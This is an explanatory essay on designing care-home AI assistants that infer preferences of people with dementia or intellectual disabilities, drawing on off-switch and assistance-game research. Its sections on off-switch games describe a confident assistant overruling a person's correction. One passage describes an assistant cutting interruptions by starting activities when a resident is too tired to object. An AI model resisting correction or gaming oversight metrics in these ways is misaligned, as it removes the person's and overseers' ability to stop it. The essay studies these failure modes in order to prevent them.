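Doctors use the same rule to decide whether to treat someone before they are certain of the diagnosis. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write it in the equivalent form 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treatment and H is the harm. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, a doctor may treat suspected malaria even when it isn't very probable, because delay can kill, but will want near certainty before starting chemotherapy. In *How do physicians decide to treat*, Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014) surveyed 41 people, nearly all practising physicians, and found that fewer chose to treat as the benefit shrank relative to the harm. A model that included intuition and regret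 predicted their choices better than the formula alone.

Here are some illustrative values for a care-home assistant:

| Decision | Benefit if right | Harm if wrong | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play music that the resident can easily stop | 2 | 1 | 33% |
| Move her wash from the evening to the morning | 10 | 30 | 75% |
| End a life-saving treatment that she seems to refuse | 1 | Anywhere from 1 to 99, depending on who is judging | 50% to 99% |

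The wrong song costs her a minute of annoyance. The wrong washing time could upset her every morning until somebody works out why.

The treatment decision shouldn't rest on this rule alone. A man might pull his arm away whenever a nurse connects him to a dialysis machine. His sister thinks that letting him die by mistake would be 99 times as bad as treating him against his will, and his brother thinks the two are equally bad. If the assistant is 90% sure that he is refusing, the rule favors continuing dialysis by the sister's values and stopping it by the brother's. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues add a term for how heavily the patient weighs the harms, but this man can't supply it. The 90% is also doubtful, because he may be refusing the needle rather than the dialysis. The people with legal authority have to decide, under the standards that apply to him.

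The assistant can still ask the nurse to pause. Taking ten minutes to look for a sore arm usually does little harm, so even a small chance that he is objecting justifies the pause.

*Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes a version of the rule with a middle zone, in which doctors order more tests before they decide. In that zone, an assistant could ask another question. If answering takes c points of effort from the resident and her answer is always right, asking is better than doing nothing when p is above c/B, and better than acting at once when p is below 1 − c/H. In the washing-time example, if a question takes 3 points of effort, the assistant should leave the routine alone below 30%, ask between 30% and 90%, and make the change above 90%. If she is so tired that a question takes 8 points, it is never worth asking, and the 75% threshold applies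 again. The assistant could also wait until tomorrow.

### Why an unsure machine has reason to accept correction

In an assistance game, a person helps a machine find out what she wants. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined a game in which a person and a robot are both rewarded according to what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is. If she wants coffee, the robot is rewarded for getting it for her. The robot therefore has a reason to ask questions, and she has a reason to teach it. Early versions allowed about ten possible goals, while *AssistanceZero* (2025) works with about 10⁴⁰⁰.

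*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple game to study when a robot should let a person switch it off. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow or stop it.

Suppose an assistant is deciding whether to take a woman into the garden. It estimates a 70% chance that she would enjoy the trip, worth 10 points, and a 30% chance that she would hate it, worth minus 20. Going at once is worth 1 point on average. Proposing the trip and waiting for her answer is worth 7, if she always stops the trips she would hate and allows the others. Letting her overrule the assistant therefore adds 6 points on average, even though she will probably agree to go.

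This depends on how reliable her replies are:

| How sure the assistant is that she would enjoy the trip | Value of going at once | Value of waiting if her reply is always right | Value of waiting if it is right 80% of the time | Accuracy below which ignoring her scores better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 4.4 | 54% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 7.4 | 90% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 7.9 | 98% |

An assistant that is 95% sure what a woman wants would overrule her if her replies are right four times out of five. That would be good for her on average if the 95% were correct, but the figure might come from a carer's mistake or a bug. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) argues that the first version of an advanced system may well contain errors, so we should want it to accept correction even when it is this confident.

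Some software never defers to people because it doesn't represent its own uncertainty. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned from 30 noisy choices. The robot never deferred when it kept only its single best estimate of the human's preferences, but it sometimes deferred when it kept a range of possibilities.

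They also show that the case for deferring to the human gets weaker when replying takes effort. An assistant that tries to save people effort therefore has more reason to stop consulting those who find replying exhausting. A designer can limit this by leaving "stop" out of the calculation. The assistant can estimate whether the person wants to go to the garden, but if she signals "stop", it stops.

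### Corrections that are faint or easy to misread

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch, but they say the same argument clearly wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability.

The distinction is right, but software may not be able to make it. A man with an unsteady hand and a man who doesn't understand the question can produce the same mixture of yeses and noes. Mindermann and Armstrong argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't reveal the preferences of someone whose rationality is unknown. The assistant needs outside information, such as how he does on questions with known answers and how steadily he can press a switch when nothing depends on it.

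A clear correction can also fail if the assistant starts out too confident. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show this in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) with a robot that helps build a shape from blocks. The same arithmetic applies to a man in a self-steering wheelchair. At a junction, the left corridor leads to the garden and the dining room, and the right leads only to the dining room. The two routes to the dining room are equally good.

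The assistant is 75% sure that he wants the dining room, and he points left. He would certainly do that if he wanted the garden, but he would also do it half the time if he wanted the dining room. The probability that he wants the garden rises from 25% to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.375), or 40%. The dining room is still more likely, so the assistant takes him there. It would also take him there if he pointed right. Whenever the assistant starts out more than two-thirds sure of the dining room, it takes him there whichever way he points, even if he wants the garden.

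Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose to fix this by having the robot treat the person's move as a deliberate signal. If the man wanted lunch, he could avoid confusion by pointing right, so pointing left must mean the garden. They prove that this works in a class of simple games. But the method assumes that he chooses his movements with the robot's reasoning in mind, and many people with profound intellectual disabilities probably don't. For them, the wheelchair could stop where the two routes divide and let them choose again.

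The assistant and the person may also know different things. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that has code for deleting files. The assistant can see whether the code is for an older or a newer operating system, but only the user knows which system the computer runs. If the assistant asks whether to run the code, the user has to answer without knowing which type it is. An assistant that always asks scores 1 point on average. It scores 1.75 if it asks only about the newer type and runs the older type without asking, because the older type does little damage if it fails. Garber and colleagues also prove that adding a limited channel of communication can make the best assistant defer less. So giving a resident a yes/no switch doesn't guarantee that an assistant will consult her more often.

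### What silence means

*A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, by Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, reports an online study in which people trained an animated dog to chase rats out of a cornfield. Most often, participants rewarded correct moves and ignored wrong ones, so their silence meant the move was wrong; 125 people mostly did this. Six responded mostly to wrong moves and ignored correct ones, 93 usually responded to both, and three rarely responded at all. Software that inferred each trainer's habits learned the whole task in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for software that assumed trainers were equally likely to respond to correct and wrong moves.

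Researchers can also decide in advance what silence will mean. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes an experiment in which researchers told trainers whether the software would treat silence as positive or negative feedback. Telling people this helps only those who understand the instruction.

A care-home resident's silence may also mean that she is exhausted. A resident might never protest at things she likes, and protest at 70% of the things she dislikes when she is rested but only 10% when she is exhausted. If she is equally likely to like or dislike a new activity, her silence when rested raises the probability that she likes it from 50% to 1 / (1 + 0.3), or 77%. Her silence when exhausted raises it to only 53%. If her arm is trapped under a blanket and she can't protest at all, her silence leaves the probability at 50%.

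The way someone objects can mislead software too. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) proposes that robots learn from the type of feedback a person chooses. If someone turns a robot off instead of correcting it, the robot can infer that this was the better response. But a man who can press only one switch may turn off a feeding robot because he has no way to say "smaller spoonfuls". The software should account for which kinds of feedback he can give.

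### A checking routine for one preference

Arthur is an invented care-home resident with dementia who says only a few words. The home has an assistant that runs on a tablet and can control the radio and the television. To find out which he prefers after lunch, it could do the following:

1. Show him pictures of the radio and the television, and turn on whichever he touches.
2. Repeat the choice the next day with the pictures swapped, in case he always touches the same side.
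3. Offer the choice in another form. A carer holds out the real radio and the television remote, in case he was choosing the prettier picture.
4. Turn off what he chose for 30 seconds, watch for a reaction, and turn it back on. On another day, do the same with the other option, because he may react to any sudden silence.
5. Let him stop at any point.
6. Record the date of each observation, its source and what the assistant inferred from it.

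The log might look like this:

| Day | What happened | Source | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Touched the radio picture on the left | Tablet | Weak evidence for the radio |
| Tuesday | Touched the radio picture on the right | Tablet | Probably not just a habit of touching one side |
| Wednesday | Took the real radio | Joan, a carer | The choice doesn't depend on the pictures |
| Thursday | Reached for the speaker when the music stopped | Camera, checked by Joan | Probably wanted it back |
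| Friday | Did nothing when the television stopped | Camera, checked by Joan | Sudden silence alone may not bother him |
| Saturday | Pushed the radio away after three minutes | Joan | Stop now, and check for pain or noise |

By Friday the assistant has enough evidence to put the radio on after lunch, because a mistake would do Arthur little harm, but not enough to cancel the evening when he watches football with his son. Reaching for the speaker once is weaker evidence than a reinforcer assessment would give. Step 4 is unsuitable for someone like Gerard, who may have injured himself partly because therapists kept taking things away.

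The source column stops the assistant from counting one opinion several times. If Joan tells two colleagues that Arthur loves the radio and they both enter it in the log, both entries still record only Joan's opinion. The assistant also shouldn't enter its own predictions as evidence. If Arthur used a speech device that completes his sentences, his messages should count only to the extent that the device had passed a message-passing test.

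The assistant can use the dates to decide when to check again. Butler and Graff found that leisure preferences can change a lot within a year, so the home might let this entry expire after three months.

### When someone withdraws assent

On Saturday, Arthur withdrew his assent by pushing the radio away. When he does that, the assistant should turn it off at once, however confident it is that he likes music. People who know him should write a list of the ways he objects. The assistant should stop when it detects any of these, even if the movement might be accidental, because an unnecessary pause usually does little harm. If stopping midway would be dangerous, as when a hoist has lifted him halfway out of bed, it should lower him safely.

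Arthur's push may not show how much of the session he wants to stop. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* considers a robot that can make 100 proposals in a row to a person who can only approve a proposal or tell the robot to shut down. If she rejects the first proposal by saying "shut down", the best robot stays on, because she might like another one. Adding a "wait" reply fixes this, because she can then reject a proposal with "wait" and say "shut down" only when she wants the robot off. Arthur can only push, so the assistant should end the session and let a carer decide whether to offer something else later. Before it starts again, it should look for a new sign that he is willing.

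Developers should be careful about rewarding an assistant for rarely being interrupted. The assistant could reduce interruptions by offering things Arthur likes, but also by starting activities at eight in the evening, when he is too tired to push anything away.

### How a system can shape what it measures

An assistant that keeps only the most successful activities can gradually narrow a person's life. Suppose a woman likes ten activities equally and accepts each offer 70% of the time, depending on how she feels. Every month, the assistant offers each activity twice and permanently drops any that she refuses both times. Each activity has a 9% chance of being dropped in any month, so it has about a 32% chance (0.91¹²) of lasting a year.

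After a year, the assistant offers only about three of the ten activities, although the resident's tastes haven't changed. She still accepts 70% of its offers, so its success rate doesn't show that the range has narrowed. To prevent this, the assistant could reserve perhaps one offer in five for new activities or ones it has dropped, and report how many different activities it offered each resident.

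A person's tastes may also change in response to the assistant's questions and offers. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes preferences as having several layers, from momentary wants to lasting values, and as partly formed through interaction. It cites research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, especially when their original preference was weak. Asking someone to choose can therefore change the preference it is supposed to measure. If the assistant offers the radio every day, Arthur may come to prefer it partly because he is used to it.

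Kanwal and Tran propose limits on how a system may influence people. One is that a person should still endorse what happened when they look back on it. But many of the people discussed here can't express that judgement in words, and the system may also have shaped their later preferences. Kanwal and Tran also discuss a proposal to allow only policies that are at least as good as inaction by every set of preferences the person might come to have. They object that this would often lead the system to do nothing. In a care home, doing nothing can also shape people, since someone who gets tea every day for ten years will probably come to expect it.

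Adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to limited options, make this harder. A man who has lived in an institution for 30 years may choose to stay in his room whenever staff offer him a trip. Kanwal and Tran cite feminist and critical race scholars who argue that we can't take preferences at face value when people formed them under inequality. But staff could use that argument to dismiss any choice they dislike. They can respect his refusal today and still make other choices easier, perhaps by offering him five minutes by the front door with a carer he trusts. If he still prefers his room after several outings that he could end whenever he wanted, they should accept that.

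### When there is no settled preference to find

Some people can't choose between two options because neither is better, yet the two aren't equally good. Wang (2026), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, calls such options incommensurable and describes a test for them, which is to improve one option slightly. If the two were equal, the person should now prefer the improved one, so if they still have no preference, the options were probably incommensurable.

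Suppose Tom chooses a massage half the time and a trip to the garden the other half. His carers could add quiet music to the massage, after checking that he prefers massages with it. If he still splits his choices evenly, the options may be incommensurable. But he may be choosing at random, or the music may make too little difference to show up in his choices. If the music raised the share of massages from 50% to 70%, his carers would need nearly 50 choices to have a good chance of detecting the change.

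Wang argues that AI agents designed to optimise can't tell incommensurable options from equally good ones. If an agent gives each option a single score, one score must be higher or the two must be equal. Benavoli and colleagues let a person reply that they can't choose between two options, and an assistant could likewise record that Tom can't choose between the massage and the garden. It could then alternate between them. But Tom couldn't alternate between living near his sister and staying with a carer he has known for 20 years, and tossing a coin seems wrong. The assistant should instead report that it found no preference, so that nobody presents the final decision as Tom's.

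### What a fair evaluation would include

Evaluators should test such a system with people from the group it is for, not actors following a script. They should compare the system's answers with choices that participants make without its help, not only with a carer's opinions. The comparison should use data from days that the developers didn't use for training.

Results for each person matter more than the average. If the system is right 88% of the time for nine people and 28% for the tenth, its average is still 82%. For yes-or-no answers, 28% is much worse than guessing, so the system has probably confused the tenth person's yes with her no.

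Evaluators should also report errors by severity. Playing the wrong song, changing someone's routine for a week and missing a sign of pain shouldn't count equally. An independent observer could watch recordings for signs of objection, and record how often the system missed them and how long it took to stop.

Finally, the system should be able to answer "no inference". Compare two systems on 100 questions, with one point for each right answer and none for "no inference":

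| | System that always answers | System that can answer "no inference" |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 75 | 54 |
| Wrong | 25 | 6 |
| No inference | 0 | 40 |
| Score if each mistake costs 1 point | 50 | 48 |
| Score if each mistake costs 3 points | 0 | 36 |

The two systems are about equally useful for choosing music, but the cautious one is much better for changing a care routine, where mistakes do more harm. However, a system could avoid every mistake by never answering, or get a high average score by answering only for people who can point. Evaluators should therefore report how often the system answered for each participant, including those who barely move.
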